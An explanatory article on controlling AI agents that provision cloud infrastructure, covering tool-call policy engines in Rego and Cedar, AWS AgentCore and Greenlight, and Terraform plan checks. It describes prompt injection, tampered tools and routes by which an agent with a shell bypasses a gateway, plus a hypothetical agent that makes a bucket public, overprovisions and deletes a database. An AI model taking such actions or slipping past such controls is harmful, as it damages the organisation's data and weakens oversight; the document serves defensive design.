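# Layered controls for AI agents that provision cloud infrastructure

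## How an AI agent provisions cloud infrastructure, and what can go wrong

Cloud infrastructure is the machines, storage, databases and networks that organisations rent instead of owning. Engineers have long set it up through web consoles, scripts and code, and AI agents now do part of that work. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. HashiCorp's *Autonomous infrastructure*, a promotional article from the maker of the provisioning tool Terraform, describes agents that create resources, respond to incidents and carry out repairs. The article gives no figures for how common this is, but the necessary tools are now ordinary commercial products.

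Access that lets an agent create a database often lets it delete one too, so organisations put controls between the agent and the infrastructure. These fall into six kinds: policy engines that evaluate an agent's tool calls, checks on infrastructure code, permission limits in the cloud account, admission control in container clusters, inspection of outbound network traffic, and budgets and quotas. Each acts at a different point between a request and a running machine, and what it can stop depends on what the agent submits and which system receives it.

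### APIs, credentials, code and clusters

A cloud API is the interface through which a provider accepts requests to create, change and delete resources. A request contains an operation (such as creating a storage bucket), parameters (such as the bucket's name, its region and who may read it) and a credential.

The credential is a key or token that proves which identity is making the request. The provider looks up that identity's permissions and accepts or refuses the request. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the identity is often a "role", and Identity and Access Management (IAM) holds the permissions. An agent has no identity unless somebody creates one for it. AWS explains on its security blog that an agent on a developer's laptop uses whatever credentials the developer configures, and that without further controls developers often give it their administrator credentials, a shared development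 role or even a production role. On a hosting platform, the agent gets a role that the organisation chose when it set up the platform.

A developer's administrator role can delete any storage object because the developer is supposed to know which ones matter. An agent that borrows the developer's credentials gets the same permission without that judgement, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds.

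Infrastructure as code means files that describe the desired cloud resources, which a tool such as Terraform then creates. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) contrasts such declarative descriptions with manual administrator actions. For example, a file might specify one private bucket and two machines, and the tool works out the API calls needed to create them. Terraform first produces a plan that lists the proposed changes, then makes them in a step called apply. A person or a program can read the plan and object before the apply step. If somebody later changes a resource without updating the files, the resource no longer matches its description, which engineers call drift.

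A Kubernetes cluster runs containers, which are programs packaged with the libraries they need. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines the cluster as a control plane plus a set of worker machines, called nodes. Users describe what they want in files called manifests. The smallest thing they can ask for is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together. The nodes are usually rented cloud machines, but the cluster has its own API and permissions, so it can be pictured as a smaller cloud inside the larger one.

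### Three routes to a change

The code pipeline is the route with the most built-in review. The agent writes or edits Terraform files in a shared repository. An automated pipeline then produces a plan and applies it after any approval the organisation requires. In a careful set-up, the pipeline holds the cloud credential, so the agent can propose a change but cannot make it. Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), a blog post giving its two authors' personal views, describes infrastructure code as the system of record for company platforms today because it provides a versioned history, a plan that people can review and a way to correct drift.

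Configuration determines how much of a pause this route contains. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* describes a server that lets an agent start Terraform runs and read the resulting plans in structured form, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, the agent can start a run that only plans, or one that applies the plan after approval. The agent can't give that approval or start a run that destroys infrastructure unless an operator turns on a separate setting, which also lets it start runs that are approved automatically. The setting restricts destructive operations but not all other important operations. For example, the tool that grants a team access to a project works without it.

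An agent can call a cloud API directly, with no files, plan or pipeline. In July 2025, AWS released a developer preview of a server that let models turn plain-language requests into valid AWS commands, including commands that create and modify resources (AWS, 2025). On 6 May 2026, it made a managed server generally available that lets an agent call any AWS API with a single tool (AWS, 2026). According to the AWS launch post, the tool can perform more than 15,000 operations, all under the user's existing credentials. An agent with a command shell doesn't need the server, since it can run the provider's ordinary command-line program.

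AWS also says in the launch post that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use the command line rather than infrastructure code, and that they write permission policies far broader than necessary. AWS gives no measurements, and it makes the claim while introducing a product that it presents as the remedy. If the claim is even roughly right, though, agents will usually provision directly through the command line unless someone steers them to infrastructure code.

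The remaining route goes through the cluster's own API. Kubernetes documentation describes the API server as the point through which users, the cluster's parts and outside components all communicate. An agent typically sends it a manifest, and the Kubernetes guide to API access, in its edition for version 1.35, sets out what happens next:

1. Authentication establishes who is asking. A request that fails gets error 401.
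2. Authorisation compares the user, the action and the type of object with the user's permissions. A request that fails gets error 403.
3. Admission control examines the contents of the object, and can modify or reject it.
4. The API server validates the object and writes it to storage.

Authorisation can establish that an agent may create pods in some part of the cluster, but the cluster checks what kind of pod the agent is creating only at admission. That check matters because manifests are easy to get wrong. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation* points out that a typical production application may need dozens of interlinked objects, that an error in any one can cause an incident, and that language models do make errors in the parameters.

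### Why a control on one route misses the others

A control can act only on requests that reach it. A check on Terraform plans misses direct API calls because they produce no plan. Terraform may later detect the change as drift, but it compares only the resources it manages, so a new bucket that an agent created by direct call might never appear in a plan. Admission control acts only on requests to one cluster's API server, so it can't block a request to delete a database that goes to the cloud provider's API. The cloud's permission system can block an agent from creating a machine, but it doesn't check the agent's request to a cluster to run a container on an existing machine.

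A change made through one route can also trigger a call through another. If a manifest specifies a load balancer, or more pods than the nodes can hold, software in the cluster may call the cloud API automatically. That call uses the cluster's credential, so limits on the agent's role don't apply to it.

An agent can have what AWS calls "two paths to the same AWS API", and some permission rules cover only one of them. AWS's managed servers label every call they pass on, so a rule can refuse deletions that come through the server while still allowing the developer's own. If the agent uses the command line instead, its calls lack the label and the rule has no effect. AWS treats this as a limit of the feature rather than a fault, which seems fair, but a team that relied on such a rule alone would have less protection than it supposed. The underlying role's permissions apply on both paths, so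 if the role cannot delete objects, neither can the agent. AWS also suggests removing general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them.

### Five harms

Five kinds of harm cover most of what an agent can do wrong while provisioning.

- Deleting something valuable means removing a resource whose contents the organisation needs and cannot recreate from code. Terraform can rebuild an empty database, but it cannot rebuild the records.
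- Exposing a resource means making storage, a machine or a service reachable by people who should not be able to reach it.
- Creating too much means starting more resources, or larger ones, than the task requires. The usual cost is money, though surplus machines can also use up capacity that other teams depend on.
- Widening permissions means giving an identity or a running program more power than its task needs. The damage may be nil on the day, and the extra power makes every other harm easier later.
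- Sending data to an unapproved place, or fetching code from one, happens over the network. Often the agent has finished by then, and the program it deployed does the sending.

A safeguard can reduce some of these harms but not others. For example, AWS's managed server lets an agent run short scripts in a sandbox that has no network access but inherits the user's permissions. This limits how a script can send data out but does nothing to prevent deletion.

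AWS's security post lists four possible causes of harm. An agent may hallucinate and treat production data as temporary files during a clean-up. Someone may redirect the agent by planting text in material it reads, which is known as prompt injection. The agent may reason badly and conclude, while analyzing storage costs, that heavily used data is unused. Or an attacker may have tampered with one of the agent's tools so that it copies data out under the agent's permissions. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they show why controls focus on the request. A rule against deleting production data works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

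### Preventing, limiting and detecting

A preventive control blocks a request before it takes effect. A limiting control lets requests through but caps the combined damage they can do. One example is a quota, which limits how many resources or how much capacity may exist at once but allows any request below that limit, whether or not the particular machine is sensible. A detective control records what happened or raises an alarm about it.

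*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes detection, in which monitoring tools trace API calls and log errors while an agent runs, from prevention, in which checks block a forbidden configuration before the model can invoke it. Kubernetes has both, with admission control for prevention and an audit log for detection.

How much detection helps depends on the harm. An alert about idle GPU machines within the hour prevents most of the wasted spending. An alert about a public bucket may come after an outsider has already found it. If a database without a backup is deleted, the log does little more than identify who deleted it. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, classes calls that pass through AWS's managed servers as "data events" and records them only if the customer enables that type of logging.

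### Who decides, and what actually blocks

Prevention has two parts, deciding and enforcing, and confusing them causes trouble. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them in its *Glossary* for zero-trust security, an approach in which no request is trusted automatically. A policy decision point evaluates the applicable policies to reach a decision, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision when somebody requests a protected resource. The policy engine, software that takes a described request and a set of rules and returns a decision, belongs to the deciding part. NIST's separate *policy enforcement point* entry describes the enforcement point as the mechanism that "actually protects" the resource.

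Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, follows this division by design. Other software sends it structured data and requests a decision; Open Policy Agent evaluates the data against its rules and returns an answer. The software that made the request must then do any blocking. A rule that correctly denies a request therefore has no effect if a pipeline script ignores the decision, or if the request takes a route that never queries Open Policy Agent. When the policy engine is down, the enforcement point must either fail open, which lets requests through, or fail closed, which refuses them.

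Many teams put rules in the agent's prompt, such as tagging every resource and never touching production. These rules influence what the model requests, but no component checks the finished request against them and blocks it if it breaks them. For this reason, "enforcement" is the wrong word in Microsoft's post, which claims that guardrails "move into the agent", with policy enforcement for security, cost and compliance placed in agent instructions. The rules also share the model's attention with everything else the agent reads, including text that an attacker may have written.

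The post's design includes two further controls in case the instructions fail. Scanners block faulty code before it joins the main codebase, and after them Azure Policy, a service in Microsoft's cloud, can deny a non-compliant deployment whatever the agent intended. AWS starts instead with permissions, telling its customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (2025) presents the same idea as a design principle that shifts responsibility for safety from the model to the architecture around it.

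Good instructions and checks that the agent runs on its own work are still worth having, since they probably reduce the number of bad requests that the other controls have to catch. HashiCorp describes an agent that validates Terraform code, runs trial plans, explains the failures and recommends repairs. Such checks become enforcement only when something outside the agent stops the process after a failure. To tell whether a control is enforced, one can suppose that the agent ignores its entire prompt and see what still blocks the request.

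### A running example

A developer asks an agent to build an environment for batch processing on GPUs, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. Batch processing means running a queue of jobs with no user waiting. The environment should be in a test account and needs a storage bucket for inputs and results, two GPU machines as nodes in a Kubernetes cluster, and a containerised job that reads from the bucket. The agent builds all of it but makes five mistakes.

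| What the developer wanted | What the agent does | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A private storage bucket | Makes the bucket public | Exposing a resource |
| Two GPU machines | Creates eight | Creating too much |
| An ordinary container | Gives the container host privileges | Widening permissions |
| A job that contacts approved addresses only | Deploys a job that sends data to an unlisted host | Sending data to an unapproved place |
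| No change to existing databases | Deletes an old database that it takes for a duplicate | Deleting something valuable |

The word "host" has two meanings in the table. Host privileges concern the machine that runs the container. A container is normally isolated from that machine, but according to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*, a pod with privileged settings can bypass this isolation and, for example, reach the node's own network. The same standards bar privileged containers even at Baseline, the more lenient of their two restrictive levels. An unlisted host is a network destination that is not on the organisation's list of approved addresses.

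The example involves no attacker. Every request is well formed, and the agent's credentials permit each one. Despite the account's name, the old database holds records that exist nowhere else. The requests for the bucket, the machines and the deletion could go through the code pipeline or direct API calls, while those for the container and its job go through the cluster's API. The data leaves only when the job runs, which may be well after the agent reports that the work is complete.

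## Policy engines that check an agent's tool calls

An agent can change cloud infrastructure only through tools. The language model writes the name of a tool and some parameters, and the program that runs the model, often called a harness, carries out the call. A policy engine can check the call before the harness carries it out. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan argue for this kind of check. They don't trust the model to enforce its own limits, and they consider checks written into each tool more reliable but hard to audit once there are many tools. They therefore want a single checkpoint outside the model and the tools. AWS sells such a checkpoint, though the argument doesn't depend on its product.

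### One tool call, step by step

The agent in the running example has to create a storage bucket. With a policy engine in place, the call goes through four steps.

1. The agent proposes a call to a tool, here `create_resource`, with parameters such as the account, the type of resource and whether the public may read it.
2. A gateway, which is a server between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call and turns it into structured data. It can add facts that the model did not supply, such as the user's identity from a signed login token.
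3. The policy engine evaluates this data against its rules and returns a decision.
4. The gateway enforces the decision. It either forwards the call to the tool or returns an error to the agent.

The gateway and the policy engine can come from different companies. Nirmata's *Policy Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026) describes a design in which Amazon's gateway passes each call to a small function that extracts the user's identity and role, the tool's name and the parameters. Nirmata's policy engine, Kyverno, then evaluates this information.

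When the policy engine refuses a tool call, the agent keeps running. It reads the error and may ask the developer for help or try another tool that does the same job. The rules therefore have to cover every tool that can create a bucket.

### The same rule in Rego and Cedar

Open Policy Agent evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. It accepts any structured data and has no built-in notion of a user or a tool, which is why teams can also run it on Terraform plans and Kubernetes objects. This rule lets the agent create resources only in the test account:

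```rego
package agent

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "create_resource"
    input.account == "test"
}
```

The word `input` stands for the data from the gateway. Both conditions in the braces must hold for `allow` to be true, and the `default` line makes it false in every other case. Suppose the gateway submits these two calls, one after the other:

```json
{"tool": "create_resource", "account": "test", "type": "bucket", "public": true}
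{"tool": "create_resource", "account": "production", "type": "bucket", "public": true}
```

For the call to the test account, both conditions hold, so `allow` is true and the gateway forwards the call. For the call to the production account, the account condition fails, so `allow` takes its default value of false and the gateway refuses the call. The agent's attempt to delete the old database also fails, even though the database is in the test account, because the engine refuses any call that no rule allows (default denial), and no rule allows the deletion tool.

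The engine also allows a mistake, the public bucket in the test account, because the rule doesn't check `public`. Adding the condition `input.public == false` would block the bucket, but someone has to anticipate the mistake to add it in time.

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed for authorisation alone. A Cedar rule concerns a principal (who is asking), an action (here, the tool), a resource (here, the gateway) and a context that holds the call's parameters. The same rule for Amazon's gateway would look roughly like this:

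```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CloudTool__create_resource",
  resource
)
when { context.input.account == "test" };
```

Cedar denies by default, so this rule needs no `default` line. A rule can also begin with `forbid`, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides all matching `permit` rules, regardless of their order. Rego can express more, since its result may be a number, a list or a whole document. Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which keeps evaluation fast and lets other software analyse the rules mathematically.

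### Missing data, false data and an unreachable engine

Without its `default` line, the Rego rule would return nothing for the production call, rather than `false`, because Rego leaves a value undefined when none of its rules apply. Open Policy Agent's server would then send a successful response with no result, and a gateway that blocks only on `false` would forward the call. A gateway should therefore forward a call only on an explicit `true`. This also covers a misspelled rule name, since a query for a rule that doesn't exist is undefined too.

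A missing input field can cause a policy to refuse a call or to allow it. A condition that requires a value fails when the value is absent, so the rule above refuses a call that names no account. But a rule that only excludes a value can allow a call when the field is missing. For example, `not input.production` in Rego holds both when the field is false and when the gateway never filled it in.

Cedar raises an error when a rule reads a missing field, and skips the rule. Skipping a `permit` rule can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a `forbid` rule can let through a call the rule was meant to block. A rule can avoid this error by first checking that the field exists with Cedar's `has` operator, which HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates. For example, a careful rule against public buckets would forbid creation unless the `public` field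 exists and is false.

False data is harder to catch, because the engine can't compare its input with the outside world. AWS illustrates this with a shop's discount tool. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's call. In the running example, the account name also comes from the model. If the tool uses that name to select a credential, a call marked `test` goes to the test account. But if the tool ignores the name and uses the credential its operator configured, the engine may approve a call marked `test` that changes production, even without any deliberate deception. It is safer for the gateway to take the account from the credential.

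When the engine doesn't respond, blocking the tool call (failing closed) is sensible for most provisioning, because a delay in creating a storage bucket does less harm than an unchecked deletion. But an engine outage then stops all the agents' work, which may tempt someone to switch the check off.

Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* describes a related case in which a user attached an engine to an existing Amazon gateway whose role lacked permission to access it. The gateway returned an internal error and the evaluation never ran, so in effect it failed closed. This one misconfiguration doesn't establish how the gateway behaves in a real outage. The error differed from an ordinary refusal, which mentions policy enforcement, so operators can count the two separately.

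### Policy checks in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for hosting agents and connecting them to tools. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Operators store Cedar rules in a policy engine and attach the engine to a gateway, which then refuses every call that no rule permits. The engine has no effect until then. Trend Micro's *Configure policy engine for AgentCore Gateway* lists creating the engine, defining the rules and associating the engine with a gateway as separate steps, so an operator can do the first two and forget the last.

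The gateway has two modes, `ENFORCE` and `LOG_ONLY`. In `ENFORCE`, it blocks calls that the engine denies. In `LOG_ONLY`, the engine still makes its decisions, but the gateway doesn't block any calls. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing rules in `LOG_ONLY` first, because a faulty rule could interrupt production work. Individual rules have a similar setting. AWS evaluates a log-only rule alongside the active ones and reports the outcome in traces and metrics, but leaves it out of the decision. Both settings are useful during a rollout, but an agent can still delete a database while either is on, even if a correct rule has logged a denial.

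AgentCore also applies the rules when an agent requests the list of tools, before it makes any call. The gateway omits tools that the rules would always deny. AWS says this removes a whole class of risk, because the model can't call a tool it doesn't know about. A model could still guess a tool's name, but the ordinary check would then refuse the call. The filter's main benefit is probably that agents attempt fewer calls that would be refused.

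AWS has since connected the feature to Bedrock Guardrails, its service for screening content. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that a Cedar rule can now set a threshold for a Guardrails confidence score, and that the gateway obtains the score and applies the rule. Although the comparison is exact, the score is an estimate, so such a rule can make mistakes that a rule about account names can't.

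### How a plain-language rule becomes a formal one

Administrators can write AgentCore rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into Cedar. AgentCore generates a schema of valid tool names and parameters from the descriptions of the available tools. It first checks each translated rule against this schema, so a rule that refers to a nonexistent tool fails immediately.

A second check turns the rule into a mathematical formula and tests whether the rule permits everything, denies everything or contains impossible conditions. For example, a rule that requires the account to be both `test` and `sandbox` can never permit a call, and a rule that allows machine counts "up to two or above two" permits any number. Any errors go back into the process to guide a correction.

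When an operator attaches rules to a gateway, AgentCore also analyses the whole set and detects, for example, a `forbid` rule that completely cancels a `permit` rule. A separate tool compares old and new versions of the rules. In an AWS example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows that exclusion to orders above 200 units. The edit looks stricter because it adds a condition, but it allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked.

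The mathematics behind such a check is simple for the rule about the test account. The property to prove is that the engine never allows the creation of a resource anywhere else:

for every call *r*, if allow(*r*) then account(*r*) = test

The software searches for a counterexample, meaning a call *r* where allow(*r*) is true and account(*r*) ≠ `test`. The rule makes allow(*r*) true only if account(*r*) = `test`, so a counterexample would need an account that both is and isn't `test`. No such account exists, so the property holds for every possible call, including calls that no tester would have tried. Real rule sets have many interacting conditions, so searching them requires a solver.

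### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced AWS Greenlight in preview on 1 December 2026 at its annual conference, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. Greenlight applies this kind of reasoning to an agent's whole set of permitted actions and automates more of the drafting. A language model drafts rules from materials the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. The service then flags conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that it looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action, which are easy to miss when a reviewer reads one rule at a time.

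Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which scenarios and which recorded calls it would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Greenlight then deploys the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. These two components do the blocking, outside the agent's harness. (AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives agents an identity of their own, at the same conference, as Inside IT reports.)

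Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-software company LoanLogics intend to use Greenlight, but both describe plans rather than results, so the evidence that it works still consists mostly of AWS's own claims. AWS chief executive Matt Garman made the strongest ones. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* quotes him as saying that the logic proves that an agent cannot break a specified rule. He also calculated that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The exact figure is nearer 37%, and it assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Formal rules prevent only the errors that break a rule. If no rule limits the number of GPU machines, an agent can start eight when its user wanted two without breaking any rule.

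### A proof covers the rule as written

Shawn Bice of AWS was more careful than Garman. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, he says a proof applies only to the policies and the system the organisation has specified and modelled, and he calls Greenlight one tool among several. The article adds that a proof doesn't confirm that the organisation chose the right rules.

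A Cedar rule can pass the standard checks and still not match its requirement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, sets a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but offers a rule with the condition `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The standard checks would not flag this rule, because it isn't contradictory and neither permits everything nor denies everything. A proof that it permits no refund above $500 would also succeed. Someone would notice the error only by comparing the rule with the intention or by testing the boundary.

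That mistake is harmless, but the same gap can lead to the loss of a database. Suppose an administrator writes that the agent must not delete important databases. The deletion tool has no parameter called "important", so the translating model might write a rule that covers only databases with the tag `critical`. The software could then prove that the engine refuses every deletion of these databases. But the old database in the running example has no tag, so if another rule permits deletion in the test account, the agent can delete it without breaking any rule.

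Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* reports AWS's claim that it also verified the correctness of the Cedar policy language itself, using Lean, a language for writing programs and checking mathematical proofs. If so, users have good reason to expect Cedar to evaluate a rule as written, even when the rule is wrong.

Formal analysis finds contradictions and unexpectedly broad permissions that people miss, and it covers cases that no test suite would include. The people who know what the organisation wants still have to review the rules, ideally with examples of calls that should pass and calls that should not.

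### Rules in the model's context

Rules for coding agents are typically kept in files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness inserts into the model's context. For *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Padmaraj Madatha of the IT company Happiest Minds Technologies examined 6,145 such configuration files from public GitHub repositories. Only 31, about 0.5%, declared explicit limits on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. He cautions that his method for detecting declarations is fragile. About 58% of the agent files had only one recorded version, although many were just a few months old.

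The study's headline figure is that 10.1% of configuration files are exact copies of files in independent repositories. This doesn't show how often people copy agent rules in particular, because 24,436 of the roughly 30,581 files counted are ordinary workflow files and only the rest are agent files.

Madatha proposes moving control into ordinary code that returns the same answer every time. His system, Rel(AI)Build, assigns each agent definition to one of five tiers, and each tier has a list of permitted tools. If a read-only agent declares a command shell, installation fails and the definition never reaches the coding tool. Just before a shell command runs, a second mechanism compares it with patterns from known software supply-chain attacks. The installer also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and stops if a definition has changed since its approval. The system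 divides the work into phases, and a phase in which agents wrote files can't end until a security scan finds no problems. If three automatic repairs fail, the system hands the problem to a person.

To test the system, Madatha compiled 237 agent definitions for seven coding tools without format errors. He then introduced 10 tampered files, 15 definitions that declared tools above their tier and 20 forbidden commands or paths. The system caught all 45. He acknowledges that this establishes little, because he wrote the detectors by hand and built the violations to match them. The test confirms that the code works as designed, but doesn't measure how many harmful actions the system would prevent in real work or how many useful ones it would block.

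His system also depends on the coding tool that runs the agent. Claude Code rejects calls to undeclared tools and can run a check before each command. In Cursor, the installer adds a check that blocks commands if the check itself fails. When he wrote the paper in June 2026, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro did little or nothing to enforce declared permissions, even when the declaration was correct.

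Even Madatha's design leaves some rules in the prompt. The system prompt for one agent with shell access lists actions the agent must not take, which the paper calls "hard constraints". The command check has patterns matching several of these and can block violations. The published list has no pattern for the instruction to run certain commands as separate steps, so that rule depends on the model following it.

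Rules in the model's context can express preferences that don't correspond to any field a policy engine can check. For example, "Use the smallest machine that will finish the job" is a good instruction for a model, but Cedar has no field to test it against. It makes sense to leave such guidance in the context and to put anything that must never happen into a rule that the gateway enforces.

### Calls that the gateway does not see

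A tool call that passes through a gateway may not show everything the tool will do. AWS's managed server exposes thousands of cloud operations through one tool, so a rule based on the tool's name must allow all of them or none. To distinguish creating a bucket from deleting a database, the rule has to check the command in the call's parameters. If a tool starts a Terraform run, the call may contain only the request to start it, and the changes appear later in the plan. A privileged container defined in a manifest is also hard to detect unless the gateway passes the manifest's contents to the policy engine as structured data.

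Most rules of this kind also check each call separately. A rule that allows at most two machines per call would block a single request for eight GPU machines but allow eight requests for one machine each. Blocking those requires a running count, which the rules shown above don't keep. These rules also cannot stop the job that sends data to an unlisted host, because that job makes no tool call.

The most serious gap is that an agent with a command shell can call the cloud API directly, bypassing the policy engine. AWS describes its policy feature as intercepting all agent traffic "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateways", which doesn't cover these direct calls. The remedy lies outside the engine, in giving the cloud credential to the tools behind the gateway and keeping it out of the agent's own environment.

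## Checks on infrastructure code between plan and apply

The gateway receives only the request to start a Terraform run, so checks on the changes themselves have to wait for the plan. The plan contains more information than the tool call, including old values and deletions that are easy to miss in the code.

### From a code change to an apply

Suppose the agent in the running example has written Terraform files for the bucket and the GPU machines. A scanner reads the files in the shared repository, and a colleague merges them into the main branch, which starts a run. HashiCorp's *Run states and stages* sets out what happens next in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service. Slightly simplified, the stages are:

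1. Pre-plan: HCP Terraform can send the code to an outside system, in what HashiCorp calls a run task, and wait for a pass or a fail.
2. Plan: Terraform compares the code with the existing resources and lists the changes it would make.
3. Checks on the plan: policy engines and further run tasks evaluate the list.
4. Confirmation: the run pauses until someone with permission approves or discards it.
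5. Apply: Terraform makes the changes.

If the outside system doesn't answer a run task within ten minutes, HCP Terraform counts the task as failed. A failed mandatory task stops the run, while a failed advisory task only adds a warning, so during an outage a mandatory task fails closed and an advisory one fails open. Tasks can also run after the apply, but these can only be advisory because the infrastructure already exists.

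The confirmation stage is optional. If a team turns on auto-apply, a run that passes its checks goes straight to the apply, as long as a new commit or a user with permission to apply started it. The last human decision may then be the merge, when the reviewer has the code but may not have the final plan. If the agent's own account has permission to apply, a change can go from request to finished infrastructure without anyone looking at it.

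### What the plan contains

Terraform uses a state file, which records which part of the code each real resource belongs to, to work out its plan. It can then export the plan as JSON, and HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* documents the format. For each resource, the exported plan lists the action (create, read, update, delete, replace or no change), the values before and after, and sometimes a reason for the action.

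A Terraform plan lists a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so a rule that searches for "delete" also finds replacements. An edit that looks harmless can cause a replacement, because cloud providers can't change certain settings on an existing resource, so Terraform has to delete it and create another with the new setting. Replacing a database loses its records unless someone restores them from a backup.

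If Terraform manages the old database, the agent can delete it by removing its description from the code. A scanner that reads the edited files will find nothing wrong, because the database is no longer in them. The plan will show a deletion, with the reason `delete_because_no_resource_config`.

Some values don't exist until the apply. The cloud provider assigns a machine's ID and network address when it creates the machine, so these values, and any setting that depends on them, are unknown when the plan is made. The plan leaves unknown values out of its `after` block and marks them in a separate `after_unknown` block. In the plan's summary of final values, an unknown setting looks the same as one that was never set.

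Values missing from a plan can include security settings. In the forum question *JSON plan output data missing?*, a disk's whole block of settings, including whether the disk is encrypted, was "known after apply". A rule that requires encryption has nothing to test in such a plan. Sometimes Terraform can't plan one resource until another exists. HashiCorp notes that, for this reason, a deployment in Stacks, a feature for deploying related infrastructure together, may need several rounds of plan and apply. Each round then needs its own check.

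### A plan rule for the public bucket

In Terraform's AWS plug-in, one way to set a bucket's access is through a resource separate from the bucket itself. The agent's mistake would appear in the plan roughly like this:

```json
{
  "address": "aws_s3_bucket_acl.results",
  "type": "aws_s3_bucket_acl",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["create"],
    "before": null,
    "after": {"acl": "public-read"},
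    "after_unknown": {"bucket": true, "id": true}
  }
}
```

The bucket's ID is unknown because the bucket doesn't exist yet, but the access setting is known. A rule in Rego, Open Policy Agent's language, can reject it:

```rego
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_acl"
    r.change.after.acl != "private"
    msg := sprintf("%s must be private", [r.address])
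}
```

The rule checks each bucket access setting in the planned changes and adds a message for any that isn't `private`. The agent's bucket is set to `public-read`, so the result contains one message. The check passes if the result is empty and fails otherwise, which is also the convention in HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform*.

Now suppose the agent's code takes the access setting from a value that is unknown until the apply. The `after` block then has no `acl` field, so the rule adds no message and the bucket passes. A second rule fixes this:

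```rego
deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_acl"
    r.change.after_unknown.acl
    msg := sprintf("%s has an unknown access setting", [r.address])
}
```

This will block some harmless buckets, but the agent can usually fix this by writing the value directly in the code. The two rules cover only one way to make a bucket public. An access policy attached to the bucket can also do so, so a complete set needs rules for that too. HashiCorp maintains a catalogue of prewritten policies, which saves teams some of this work.

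### Scanners, policy frameworks and enforcement levels

Static scanners such as Checkov check infrastructure files for known mistakes without running Terraform. They need no cloud credentials, so an agent can safely run them while it is still writing the code. But they can miss values that come from outside the files, and they don't show what Terraform is about to delete.

HCP Terraform can check the plan itself against rules written in Open Policy Agent, Sentinel (HashiCorp's older policy language) or Terraform policy, the newest of the three, which uses the same language as Terraform code. HashiCorp released Terraform policy in public beta in July 2026, according to InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026), and made it generally available on 27 October. In *Introducing tfpolicy*, HashiCorp argues that Terraform users otherwise have to handle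 several tools and policy languages. A shared language should also let more of the engineers who write infrastructure code review the rules.

Pulumi, a competing tool, lets engineers describe infrastructure in general-purpose programming languages. Its policy rules, which are grouped into policy packs, can warn or block. Pulumi evaluates them during a preview, its equivalent of a plan, and again during the update that makes the changes. The second evaluation helps when a setting's value was unknown during the preview, because by then Pulumi has created the resources that the setting depends on.

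In HCP Terraform, a rule's enforcement level determines what happens when a plan breaks the rule, and "mandatory" means different things in different frameworks.

| Framework | Warns only | Stops the run, but a person can override | Stops the run until someone fixes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform policy | Advisory | Mandatory overridable | Mandatory |
| Sentinel | Advisory | Soft mandatory | Hard mandatory |
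| Open Policy Agent | Advisory | Mandatory | None |

Even a hard mandatory Sentinel rule allows overrides if an administrator has enabled them for the whole policy set. In a promotional article about agents, HashiCorp claims that "mandatory policies cannot be bypassed", but elsewhere in the article it limits this claim to agents without permission to override or administer policies. An agent's account should have neither permission.

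HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* explains that operators set the enforcement level when they deploy a Sentinel policy, and that the policy's text doesn't contain it. Someone who reads a correct rule against public buckets therefore can't tell whether it would block a public bucket or only log a warning.

### Approved modules

A module is a reusable package of Terraform code with a few parameters. An organisation can keep tested modules in a private registry and have agents build from those instead of describing each resource from scratch. If the approved bucket module has parameters for the name and region but none for public access, the agent can't make that bucket public by setting a parameter wrongly. A module for GPU machines could reject requests for more than two.

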